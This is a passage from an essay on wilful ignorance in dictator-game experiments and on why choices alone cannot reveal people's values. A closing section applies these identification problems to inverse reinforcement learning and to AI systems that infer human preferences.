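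It is also hard to separate wanting to be fair from wanting to feel fair. Nadia would not feel guilty about taking the $6 unless she accepted, at some level, that she ought not to. But the two motives lead to different behavior when there is an easy way to feel fair without giving anything up. Nadia took the easy way, so if she noticed the button, the wish to feel fair must explain at least part of her generosity.

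### Nothing settled until she chose

All of these answers assume that Nadia had some attitude to the stranger's money before she sat down. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reasons to doubt such assumptions in gambling experiments published in 1971. One bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people picked the safer bet when choosing between the two, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them.

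Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. A choice between bets draws attention to the chance of winning, and a request for a price to the dollar amounts. Similarly, a table of payoffs may make Nadia think about the stranger, while a screen with only her own payoffs makes her think about $6 and $5. Grossman's experiment with defaults fits this view, since hardly anyone stayed ignorant when doing so required a click.

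People's standards of fairness can shift while they are choosing. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of students stuffed the same number of envelopes, but one student in each pair, the "dictator", earned more per envelope for no good reason. The dictators divided their pair's joint earnings and kept 59 percent on average. They then divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain for themselves. Among the dictators whose choices fitted Konow's theory, 39 percent favoured the stranger with the higher rate of pay. People who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally between the strangers. Some of the dictators had apparently persuaded themselves to accept a new standard of fairness.

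However, their ideas moved predictably towards what suited them. People who invented their values from nothing would not do that so reliably, or agree on an equal split when they had no stake. Most participants in tho Pesch and colleagues' experiment were also generous both times. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 90 cents, or at nothing, will probably do the same thing wherever the button is. If Nadia values it at about 25 cents, small details can tip her either way, and she may have had no settled preference between those particular options. She could still have a settled view that strangers matter somewhat less than she does.

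In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a related criticism of economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this method assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If we took away Nadia's guilt, pride, sympathy and temptation, it's not clear that she would still have any preference about the stranger's four dollars.

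Defenders of the method can answer that it doesn't need an inner agent. It assumes only that a person's attitudes ought to fit together, which most people accept about themselves. But consistency alone doesn't determine which of her choices Nadia should change. She could make them consistent by always looking and being fair, or by knowingly taking the $6.

### What would help to decide

The experiments on avoidance mostly record what people do once or twice. To choose between these answers for a particular person, we would need to see what they do and say afterwards.

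| What Nadia does later | Which answer it supports |
|---|---|
| Learns that the stranger got $1, is sorry, and pays a little to see the payoffs next time | The informed choice is closer to what she values |
| Resents having seen the payoffs, and takes the $6 openly once she no longer feels she has to justify herself | She gave because she felt compelled |
| Gives about the same amount each time in each setting, and less whenever she has an excuse | She cares about both the stranger and her image |
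| Changes her choice with the layout of the screen or the order of the questions, and regards neither choice as a mistake | She had no settled preference |

The preprint *Wigglers and the Willing* describes a design that could supply some of this evidence. Each person divides money between themselves and somebody else, between two other people, and in a situation where they can plausibly deny responsibility. Each version gives a switching point, and a higher one means more self-interest. The difference between a person's switching points with and without deniability measures how much they use the excuse. Repeating the measurements months later would help show whether they reflect something stable.

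What people say about having learned the truth would be harder to interpret. Somebody who has just seen how pigs live may feel that only a callous person would wish they hadn't seen it. Information can also change what people care about, so if they are grateful for it afterward, that shows what they value now, not necessarily what they valued before. The canteen records in Epperson and Gerster's study avoid the problem of polite answers, but a student who went back to eating meat might still have been glad to have seen the film.

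### Should a wish not to know count?

Even if Nadia sincerely wants not to know, that doesn't settle whether someone judging her welfare should give that wish any weight. Bierbrauer's *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded* begins with a case where counting every preference gives an ugly result. Albus is dividing a cake between Harry, who likes to see Draco happy, and Draco, who envies Harry. If Albus maximises the sum of their utilities, he gives Draco the larger share.

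Suppose that each boy's enjoyment of his own slice is the logarithm of its size. Harry's utility also includes 20 percent of Draco's enjoyment, and Draco's falls by 20 percent of Harry's. The total is then

0.8 × ln(Harry's slice) + 1.2 × ln(Draco's slice)

Welfare is largest when Draco gets 60 percent of the cake, so Albus punishes Harry for his kindness and rewards Draco for his envy. The philosopher Robert Goodin proposed "laundering" preferences before counting them, which here would mean ignoring Draco's envy. One justification is that people have some feelings they would not want others to act on. In a study by Weinzierl that Bierbrauer cites, most people preferred a society where everyone was richer but incomes were less equal, even though a welfare measure that counted envy ranked it lower.

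A wish not to know is easiest to respect when it affects nobody else. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but chose not to learn his risk of Alzheimer's disease. Bierbrauer treats this as a private choice, though it would be different if the disease were infectious and a vaccine could protect others. A teacher who refuses to read his students' evaluations also wants to protect his feelings, but his students get worse lessons as a result. We could weigh his comfort against their education, or disregard any wish to keep an undeserved good opinion of oneself.

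Nadia's case is more like the teacher's. If she doesn't look, she gets $6 and the stranger gets $3 on average, a total of $9. If she looks and is fair when their interests conflict, she gets $5.50 on average and the stranger gets $5, a total of $10.50. If both people's dollars count equally, her ignorance is worthwhile only if it spares her more than $1.50 of discomfort. Few of Grossman and van der Weele's dictators would pay even 50 cents to stay ignorant. Someone who would be fair after looking but won't pay 50 cents to avoid looking could feel that much discomfort only if they valued the stranger's dollar at more than 75 cents. So even if we count the wish to stay ignorant in full, it will rarely outweigh the loss to the stranger.

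It would be hard to ignore Nadia's dislike of feeling selfish altogether and still be consistent. When DellaVigna and colleagues estimated how much a fundraiser's visit harmed households, they included the discomfort of refusing. If Nadia's dislike doesn't deserve to count, it's not obvious why a householder's discomfort should. One difference is that the fundraiser chose to knock on the door, while nobody was pressing Nadia for money. Bierbrauer argues that economists can't use welfare economics to decide which preferences deserve to count, because they have to answer that question before they can begin.

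## Can an observer recover a person's values from choices alone?

To weigh Nadia's wish not to know against the stranger's loss, an economist has to find out how strong the wish is and how much she cares about the stranger. Her two choices don't settle either question, because they fit at least two descriptions of her:

- She values a stranger's dollar at 50 cents. She is fair when she can see the payoffs, but overlooks the button when she can't.
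- She values a stranger's dollar at 10 cents. She is fair when she can see the payoffs because she would feel bad about taking the money. When they are hidden, she notices the button and leaves it alone.

On the first description, taking the $6 was a mistake, and her informed choice shows what she values. On the second, taking the $6 was not a mistake, and guilt pushed her into the informed choice. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions are consistent with more than one underlying preference.

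### One choice, several explanations

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives an example with the same structure. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would commit to that now if she could. During labour she asks for one. The later choice is better for her if she had underestimated the pain, but the earlier one is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still believed in.

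More data can sometimes separate such explanations. If Nadia still doesn't look when the button fills half the screen, she probably didn't overlook it. But some questions about a person's preferences can't be answered however many choices we observe. In a companion paper, *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Köszegi and Rabin prove this for people whose happiness depends on the menu of options they had as well as on what they got. Even if such people never make mistakes, their choices are consistent with any claim about which menu makes them happiest, because choosing from a menu shows only how they rank the options on it. If everything on one menu made a person 100 units happier, she would choose exactly as before, but that menu would now be the best one for her.

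The most extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were her only option. Her choices are consistent with this description, so an observer needs common sense to reject it. A more realistic case is someone who always shares when she can. She may enjoy being able to share, or she may share out of guilt and be happier without the option.

An experimenter can't always find out which situation would make her happier by asking her in advance, because the question itself gives her a choice. Suppose her happiness is her own payoff minus her shame, and her shame is the amount by which the two people's total falls short of the largest total she could have brought about. If somebody simply hands her $6 and the stranger $1, her happiness is 6. If she has to choose between that and $5 each, taking the $6 gives her 6 − 3 = 3, so she takes the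 fair option and gets 5. Now suppose the experimenter asks which of the two splits she would rather be handed. She can bring about the fair split by asking for it, so asking for the $6 would again give her only 3. She asks for $5 each, although she would have been happier if she had been handed the $6 without being asked.

Asking people to rank menus therefore works only if choosing a menu feels different from choosing an outcome. It evidently felt different to the dictators who paid a dollar to leave. Some of those who stayed may also have wished they had never been given the choice.

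Köszegi and Rabin argue that economists should still try, using reasonable assumptions, since the standard method also relies on assumptions that no choice can confirm. Suppose a man sees a coin land heads six times in a row and accepts worse odds to bet on tails. After six tails, he accepts worse odds to bet on heads. The more likely explanation is that he thinks the other side is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy, though he might just enjoy betting on a change. Assuming he does think so, his other choices are easier to interpret. If, after six heads, he asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, he must prefer blueberries, because he thinks tails is more likely.

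This required assuming that his liking for money doesn't depend on the coin, an assumption that didn't come from his choices. Other assumptions are about when people stop making mistakes. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026), for example, assumes that mistakes disappear once a person has experienced the options. That is plausible for choosing lunch, but Nadia never experiences what it is like for the stranger to get $1.

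### Relying only on choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid assumptions about why people choose as they do. Roughly, their rule ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. If the person chooses x in one frame and y in another, the rule leaves the two unranked. It never overrules a choice, and it can't produce a cycle in which x ranks above y, y above z and z above x.

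To apply the rule, an economist has to decide which features belong to the frame and which belong to the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if somebody else chose for the person. A red car is still red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. But if somebody else decided whether the woman's $5 went to the food bank, she wouldn't have to refuse the man with the tin. By this test, refusing him is part of the frame, so her gift on Monday conflicts with her detour on Tuesday, and the rule doesn't rank either giving or keeping above the other.

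Nadia's choices conflict less than they seem to. Bernheim and Rangel define options by the information available to the chooser. Under that definition, Nadia chose a gamble when the payoffs were hidden. She didn't have that option the first time, so choosing it doesn't contradict her earlier choice.

She did turn down another plan, which was to look and then be fair if their interests conflicted. Her choices would be inconsistent if she preferred that plan to the gamble when the choice was framed differently, as many people seem to. In Grossman's study, changing the default changed the rate of ignorance by 42 percentage points. So for at least 42 percent of people, we can't use the rule to tell whether looking is better than not looking.

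An economist who wants an answer for these people has to leave out some of their choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. One economist might exclude the game with hidden payoffs because people overlook the button, and another might exclude the game with visible payoffs because it embarrasses people into giving. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone can't resolve a similar dispute about people who change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Some economists trust the earlier choice because the person is calmer, and others trust the later one because the person can feel what is at stake.

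Bernheim and Rangel also don't try to discover people's underlying values. They argue that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices. A policymaker can use their rule to tell when Nadia's choices give clear guidance, but not to explain why she made them.

### Treating attention as a cost

Someone who doesn't notice the button chooses without seeing all the options. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive. Caplin and Dean (2015) try to separate the two in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. They assume that paying attention takes effort, and test whether a person's apparent mistakes are consistent with sensibly weighing that effort against the benefits of learning more.

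Their test requires an observer who knows the true state each time and records how often the person chooses each option in each state. Suppose Omar plays the hidden-information game 100 times, 50 in the conflict state and 50 in the aligned state. In 30 of the conflict rounds and 5 of the aligned rounds, he chooses the option that pays him $5.

The test first checks whether Omar's choices make sense given what he seems to have known. On the 35 occasions when he gave up a dollar, the stranger gained $4 in 30 cases and lost $4 in 5, an average gain of about $2.86. Giving up a dollar for that is worthwhile to Omar only if he values each dollar the stranger gains at 35 cents or more. When he took the $6, it helped the stranger 45 times and hurt the stranger 20 times, so on average it was the better option for both of them. The 20 harmful choices therefore don't show that he values the stranger's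 money any less, and the method attributes them to inattention.

The test also checks whether he looks more often when looking is worth more to him. Suppose Omar values the stranger's dollar at 50 cents. Looking is worth 50 cents to him in the original game and $1.50 in a version where the stranger stands to gain $8. If he looks 60 percent of the time in the original game and 40 percent in the other, he gains an average of 90 cents from one round of each. If he swapped the two rates, he would gain $1.10 for the same amount of looking. The effort of looking can't explain this pattern if it is the same in both games.

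Caplin and Dean (2014), in a working paper with the same title, report that people in simple experiments adjust their attention to incentives as the theory predicts. In the hidden-information game, the evidence is mixed. Van der Weele and Figueroa found that more people looked when being fair cost less, as predicted, but that raising the benefit to the recipient had little effect, contrary to the theory. People in Exley and Kessler's online studies also did not clearly look more often when the payoffs were ten times as large. For someone who values a stranger's dollar at 50 cents, the larger payoffs raise the value of looking from 5 cents to 50 cents. If people were only avoiding a few cents' worth of effort, many more of them should have looked. This comparison is rough because the studies had different participants.

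Even when the test fits someone's choices, it doesn't show why they would rather not look. A person who finds clicking tedious and one who dreads the answer may both act as if looking costs 60 cents. If the person only wants to avoid the effort, it is reasonable to think that the informed choice better reflects what they value. Whether the same is true of someone who dreads the answer is an open question.

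### People who choose the same way in both frames

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with people whose choices don't depend on the frame. In their example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their personal data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out to prevent it. Suppose no one would go against the default in both cases. Then the 40 percent who opt in would also share their data if sharing were the default, and the 35 percent who opt out would also keep it private if privacy were the default. The other 25 percent follow the default. So 75 percent of customers choose consistently, and 40/75, or 53 percent, of those prefer to share.

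In general, if L is the share choosing an option in the frame that discourages it and H is the share choosing it in the frame that encourages it, then

share of consistent people who prefer the option = L / (L + 1 − H)

The formula relies on four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change which option people prefer.
- The people who see one frame are similar to those who see the other, as they would be if chance decided.
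- People who choose the same option in both frames prefer that option.
- Everyone whose choice depends on the frame moves in the same direction.

The people who switch could prefer either option, so the proportion of the whole population who prefer to share their data could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of the switchers do, to 65 percent, if all of them do.

Goldin and Reck's arithmetic can also be applied to the hidden-information game, which they didn't study, by treating the chance to stay ignorant as the frame. In the 2007 experiment, 74 percent of dictators chose $5 each when the payoffs were visible, and 37 percent did so in the conflict state when the payoffs were hidden. If hiding the payoffs made nobody fairer, 37 percent of people are always fair, 26 percent never are, and the other 37 percent are fair only when they can't avoid knowing. The share who "really" prefer the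 fair option is then between 37 and 74 percent. Among people who choose the same way in both conditions, it is 37/63, or 59 percent.

The true range is even less certain, because the lower figure comes from only 16 dictators and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 65 percent. The meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues draws on much more data. On average in those experiments, 55 percent of people were generous when they had to know the consequences, and about 39 percent were when they could avoid knowing. By the same calculation, 39 percent are always generous, 45 percent never are, and 16 percent switch. The range is then narrower, from 39 to 55 percent, and 47 percent of the consistent people prefer the generous option.

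Grossman's defaults allow a similar estimate of how many people would rather not know. Three percent stayed ignorant when doing so required a click, and 55 percent looked when looking required one. So among people who would make the same choice under either default, only about 5 percent prefer ignorance, though the share in the whole population could be as high as 45 percent.

All of these estimates assume that nobody is generous only when they can avoid knowing. Tho Pesch and colleagues followed the same people in both situations and found that 3.4 percent were. Another 60.7 percent were generous in both situations, 19.0 percent in neither, and 17.0 percent only when they had to know.

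An observer who saw only the group totals would know that 77.7 percent were generous with the payoffs visible and 64.1 percent with some of them hidden. The formula would then give 74 percent as the share of consistent people who prefer generosity, and the true figure is 76 percent. Goldin and Reck show that people who move the wrong way always pull the estimate towards one half, but here the error is small. The assumption matters much more for the range:

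| What the observer knows | Share who may prefer the generous option |
|---|---|
| Group totals, assuming nobody moves the other way | 64–78% |
| Group totals only | 42–100% |
| Both choices of every person | 61–81% |

The middle row illustrates a result that surprised Goldin and Reck. A clear majority chose generously in each situation, but the totals alone can't rule out that most people prefer to be selfish. For that to be true, many people would have to be generous only when they could avoid knowing, which is rare in the individual records.

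These ranges also depend on the assumption that people who choose consistently get what they prefer. Goldin and Reck warn that this assumption fails when the same bias affects people in both frames. Some of the 61 percent who were generous both times may have looked at the payoffs and given money mainly to think well of themselves. If so, even the lower end of the range overestimates how many people care enough about the charity to give for its sake.

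The chance to stay ignorant may also be more than a frame. If Nadia believes she owes the stranger something only when she knows about the harm, then hiding the payoffs changes what she actually prefers.

To narrow the range, an observer has to learn something about the people who switch. Goldin and Reck suggest matching them with similar people who choose consistently. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, switchers fell between the other two groups on some personality measures, so matching would probably assign some of them to each group.

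They also suggest changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want, for example by making some of them memorise a ten-digit number first. If distraction makes more people follow the frame, the difference reveals the preferences of those it affected. This might work for defaults, but it is riskier with wilful ignorance, because someone busy remembering a number may also feel less guilty. The distraction could then change the motive the experimenter is trying to hold fixed.

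### Changing who gains and who is watching

Experimenters can avoid some of these assumptions by designing the choice differently. Exley and Kessler gave the chooser's payoff to a third person. This let them estimate how much of a group's ignorance comes from concern about image, but not how much any one member cares about the other person.

Paying people to look helps to identify those who are indifferent, since they have no reason to turn down even a cent. A refusal is harder to interpret because it rules out only some combinations of concern for the stranger and discomfort at looking, and an observer can't tell from it how large either one is. Suppose someone who would be fair after looking turns down 50 cents to look in the original game. If she values each dollar the stranger receives at a dollars, then looking and being fair is worth 2a − ½ dollars more to her than staying ignorant,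 before counting her discomfort. The payment adds ½, so her discomfort must outweigh 2a dollars. She might value the stranger's dollar at 30 cents and find looking as bad as losing 70 cents, or value it at a full dollar and find looking as bad as losing $2.10.

Experimenters can also change who sees the choice. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) varied both this and how they asked the question. They offered 697 people in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation that would pay to treat five tuberculosis patients in India, which on average saves one life. Some people got a single offer of €100. Others filled in a price list, saying for each amount from €0 to €200, in steps of €10, whether they would take the money or make the donation. The computer then picked one of those amounts at random. In each session, the experimenters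 carried out the decisions of one randomly chosen pair of participants.

For half of the participants, even the experimenters couldn't connect a choice with a name. The others knew they would have to read their decision aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how prosocial it was. The table shows how many people chose the donation instead of €100.

| | Anonymous | In front of a committee |
|---|---|---|
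| Single offer | 59% | 63% |
| Price list | 48% | 72% |

An observer using the price list would conclude that about half of people value saving a life at more than €100 if they chose in private, and nearly three-quarters if they chose in public. The committee had a significantly larger effect on choices from the price list than on responses to the single offer. The differences between the two methods are less certain, since each narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

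Bénabou and colleagues had predicted this reversal. If a person values the donation at €95, turning down a single offer of €100 costs them a net of only €5 and makes them look as good as everyone else who donates. On a price list, other people may say that they would turn down €150. To match them, the person would have to exaggerate more, which isn't worthwhile if they care only a little about their image.

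Someone who cares a lot about it can claim that they would refuse any amount up to €200 and give up only €100 on average, because the computer is equally likely to pick any amount on the list. In private, 26 percent refused every amount, and in public 44 percent did. At least some of these people seem to have been responding to the audience, so their refusals may not show that they would never trade a life for money.

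To test whether price lists change people's answers for some other reason, the researchers ran a similar experiment with a voucher for the university shop. About 25 percent chose the voucher over €10 with a single offer and 30 percent with a list, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In their model, both methods give the right answer if nobody cares about their image. A gap between the methods can therefore be a sign that image is affecting the results. Finding no gap doesn't rule this out, because the two effects can cancel out at a moderate level of image concern. Anonymity doesn't solve the problem either, because the people who chose in private could still judge themselves, and they knew that an anonymous partner would see their decision.

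An observer could also measure how much each person cares about their image. *Measuring image concern* proposes a game designed to do this separately from other social preferences. If the people who score highest are also the ones who stop giving when they can stay ignorant, that would support the image explanation for them in particular.

### Asking people

Some things are easier to learn by talking to people, as Sen urged economists to do. Köszegi and Rabin give the example of envy. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each, which suggests that they don't mind having less than somebody else. But when asked how they would feel about various divisions of money, people report being less satisfied when the other person gets more. Both findings may be right, though choices alone could never reveal how. People might be happier if they and the stranger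 simply received $10 each, but feel worse if they had to take $15 from the stranger to get that result.

The same approach could help with the person who always shares. An experimenter could randomly assign some people to get $6 while a stranger gets $1, assign others to get $5 while a stranger also gets $5, and let a third group choose between the two splits, then ask everyone how satisfied they were. If those who chose to share were less satisfied than those given $6, that would be evidence that the choice itself made them worse off.

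People can also say whether they regard a choice as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave participants an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, used a similar method for economic games, but found that people didn't want to change most of the behaviour that broke the rules, which suggests that it reflected their preferences.

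An experimenter could ask Nadia whether she accepts the rule that someone who would be fair if she knew the payoffs should look at them. If she agreed, and then clicked to see them when given a second chance, she probably made a mistake the first time. But she might also click because she had just endorsed the rule and would feel like a hypocrite if she ignored it. Breaking this rule would reflect on her character, not just on her reasoning as breaking a rule about lotteries would.

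People's concern for their image affects what they say as well as what they do. Bénabou and Henkel describe how it can change answers even in anonymous surveys, since people still want to think well of themselves. Hypothetical questions make this easy, because a person can claim to be generous without giving anything up. Even someone who tries to answer honestly may not know the answer. Bénabou and Henkel note that people are often unsure how much they would sacrifice for a cause or a duty.

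Köszegi and Rabin suggest paying people when such predictions are correct. Before a person chooses, the experimenter lets her attach a small bonus to one of the options, which she receives only if she later picks that option. Nadia, for example, could attach five cents to whichever option she expects to take if she sees that her interests conflict with the stranger's. If she attaches it to the fair option and then takes the $6, she has apparently misjudged what she would do.

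The bonus has to be too small to change what she does, or she might use it to give herself a reason to be fair. But with a bonus that small, she can bet on her own generosity just because it feels good, even if she expects to lose the five cents.

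## What does an AI system learn when it learns values from such choices?

When Nadia's choices are ambiguous, an experimenter can change the game or ask her about them. An AI system that learns from existing records has only the choices and its designers' assumptions about how people choose. Reward inference means using an algorithm to estimate the goals that best explain observed behaviour. Its main form, inverse reinforcement learning, goes back to a 2000 paper by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

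In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward, a score for how good each outcome is, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this roughly corresponds to revealed preference in economics.

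An assistant that spends Nadia's money in situations she has never faced has to get her actual goals right. Engineers don't need to find the true goal when they only want a robot to copy a skilled driver, because any reward that produces good driving will do.

### From a share to a weight

Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later researchers assume instead that people choose better options more often, but not always. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a common version of this assumption, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of α times its expected utility. With two options, the formula becomes

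P(fair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (utility of fair option − utility of selfish option)))

Here α is the person's sensitivity to differences in utility. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they get closer to always choosing the better option. If α is 1 per dollar, they choose an option worth $1 more to them 73 percent of the time, and one worth $3 more 95 percent of the time. The algorithm searches for the goals that make the observed choices most likely.

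The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It applies the formula to the 2007 dictators, sets α to 1 per dollar, and treats the whole group as one person who chooses with some randomness. The only unknown is a, the weight on the other person.

When dictators could see the payoffs, the fair option was worth 4a − 1 more to them than the selfish one. For 74 percent to choose it, that difference has to be ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, so a is about 0.51.

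When the payoffs were hidden, 37 percent of dictators chose the fair option in the conflict state. If the algorithm's data include the final payoffs but not what each dictator knew, the algorithm would treat these choices as informed. It would set 4a − 1 equal to ln(0.37/0.63), or −0.53, and estimate a at 0.12.

The algorithm could also learn from the decision to look. If dictators expect to choose the best option afterwards, looking is worth 2a − ½ more than not looking. Since 56 percent looked, this difference must be ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, so a is about 0.37.

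An assistant that spent money on the dictators' behalf would act differently depending on which estimate it used:

| Choices used | Estimated a | Gives up $1 so a stranger gets $4? | Gives up $1 so a stranger gets $2.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or selfish, payoffs visible | 0.51 | Yes | Yes |
| Fair or selfish, payoffs hidden but treated as visible | 0.12 | No | No |
| To look or not | 0.37 | Yes | No |

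The estimates are imprecise because there were so few dictators. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 37 percent alone corresponds to values of a from about −0.2 to 0.4. More data would make each estimate more precise, but the estimates would still differ if people behave differently in the two games.

The estimate of 0.12 is a mistake, because a dictator who hasn't looked does better by taking the $6 whatever the value of their a. An algorithm with a record of who had looked could leave out the choices of those who hadn't. Of the dictators who looked and saw a conflict, 75 percent were fair, which gives an a of 0.52, almost the same as in the ordinary game.

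Leaving them out doesn't explain why so many people didn't look. The weight estimated from the decision to look is still 0.37, or about 0.32 if dictators expect their later choices to be partly random too. The formula with a single weight therefore can't fit both the decision to look and the later choice, even when the algorithm has a record of what everyone knew.

### Two goals that fit the same behaviour

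There are at least two ways to change the formula so that it does fit both:

- **Inattention.** The weight is 0.51, but 11 percent of dictators don't notice the button. Of the others, 63 percent look, which is 56 percent of the whole group.
- **Shame.** Everyone notices the button, and the weight is 0.37. Seeing the payoffs adds shame at being unfair, which affects choices as much as an extra 0.14 on the weight would.

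Both versions predict that 74 percent of dictators will be fair when the payoffs are visible, that 56 percent will look when the payoffs are hidden, and that those who look will make the same choices. But the versions differ on whether an assistant should give up $1 of a dictator's money so that a stranger gets $2.50. In the first version, the dictator would want the assistant to do it. In the second, the dictator would do it if they had to decide, but would rather the assistant quietly kept the dollar for them.

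Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a combination of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

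Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem applies even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They found several absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of a person's behaviour can be:

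| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does what they do regardless of any goal |
| To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best action available |
| To avoid doing what they do | Always takes the worst action available |

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe each bias in detail. A full account of anchoring, for example, would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with arguments but do not prove it.

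They did prove that a realistic explanation is about as simple as its exact opposite when both are written in a reasonable programming language. Suppose the realistic explanation is that Nadia wants money for herself and the stranger, and usually chooses what she wants. The opposite explanation is that she wants both of them to be poor and usually chooses what she doesn't want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and turning one into the other takes only a few extra lines of code. An assistant that adopted the second and competently pursued her supposed goals would throw her money away.

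Nobody would believe this about Nadia, because people assume that others mostly try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as choosing sensibly, that nobody could derive from observation alone. Since people often agree about one another's goals, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that an algorithm with a few of them could learn the rest from data.

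Wilful ignorance, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss, is a harder case for this approach. Shared assumptions rule out the opposite explanation much more easily than they establish whether Nadia overlooked the button or left it alone to avoid feeling ashamed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person, depending on details such as the order of questions.

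Asking Nadia for her reasons would help, but her answer is also behaviour, so the algorithm can learn from it only with a further assumption about when people describe their motives accurately.

### Teaching an algorithm about mistakes

Evans and colleagues give their algorithm a list of specific ways people fail to get what they want, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the value a person places on a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Suppose a person divides the value of money by one plus the number of days until they get it. They would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they would also rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because those are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

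In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An algorithm that assumes people choose well apart from random errors would have trouble explaining either route. Their algorithm can infer that both women value the café more than the doughnut shop but find doughnuts tempting when the shop is close.

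The algorithm can also infer that someone prefers the place they visit less often. In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The algorithm put a probability of 0.59 on this person preferring the café, while a version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, so the algorithm's explanations are at least ones that people find natural.

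Beth's detour resembles that of the woman who crosses the street to avoid the man with the tin. The algorithm could infer from the woman's route that she finds giving tempting and would rather not give in, which is similar to how some economists think empathy works. It could also infer that she had a false belief about the street. It could infer that she dislikes refusing people only if a programmer had included that possibility.

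The same limitation affects what it could learn from Nadia. In Evans and colleagues' examples, people's ignorance is innocent. Someone might walk to a noodle shop because they don't know it is closed, and the algorithm correctly infers that they like noodles. If it treated Nadia's ignorance the same way, it would infer that she would have been fair if she had known, and estimate her values from her informed choice. That would be right if she overlooked the button, but too generous if she noticed it. To allow for the second possibility, it would need a model in which people can want not to know, such as economists' models of self-image or shame.

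### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No list of biases will ever be complete, so it matters how far a small error in the model of behaviour can distort the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper examines this for the most common assumptions. If an algorithm assumes that people always choose the best option, any departure from that assumption can lead it to the wrong goal. It is safer to assume that people usually choose the best option, because the algorithm will then identify the best action in every situation as long as the person takes that action more often than any other.

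The dictators' choices under hidden payoffs fail this condition if the algorithm assumes the dictators knew the payoffs, which is why the estimate of 0.12 gets their preferred option wrong.

Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly every natural model of behaviour loses its guarantees if the algorithm's assumptions about what each action leads to are wrong. Their papers don't mention the hidden-information game, but it can produce this kind of error because an algorithm given only the final payoffs has no information about what dictators expected when they chose without looking.

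Getting the sensitivity wrong is less serious because, as Skalse and Abate show, it doesn't change how the algorithm ranks different ways of behaving in the situation it learned from. But the algorithm can still be wrong about a new choice. In the dictator example, raising α from 1 to 2 per dollar lowers the estimate based on informed choices from 0.51 to 0.38. Both estimates imply that $5 each is better than $6 and $1, but only the higher one implies that it is worth giving up $1 so that a stranger gets $2.50. Skalse and Abate similarly find that none of the standard models guarantees a correct result once the effects of a person's actions change.

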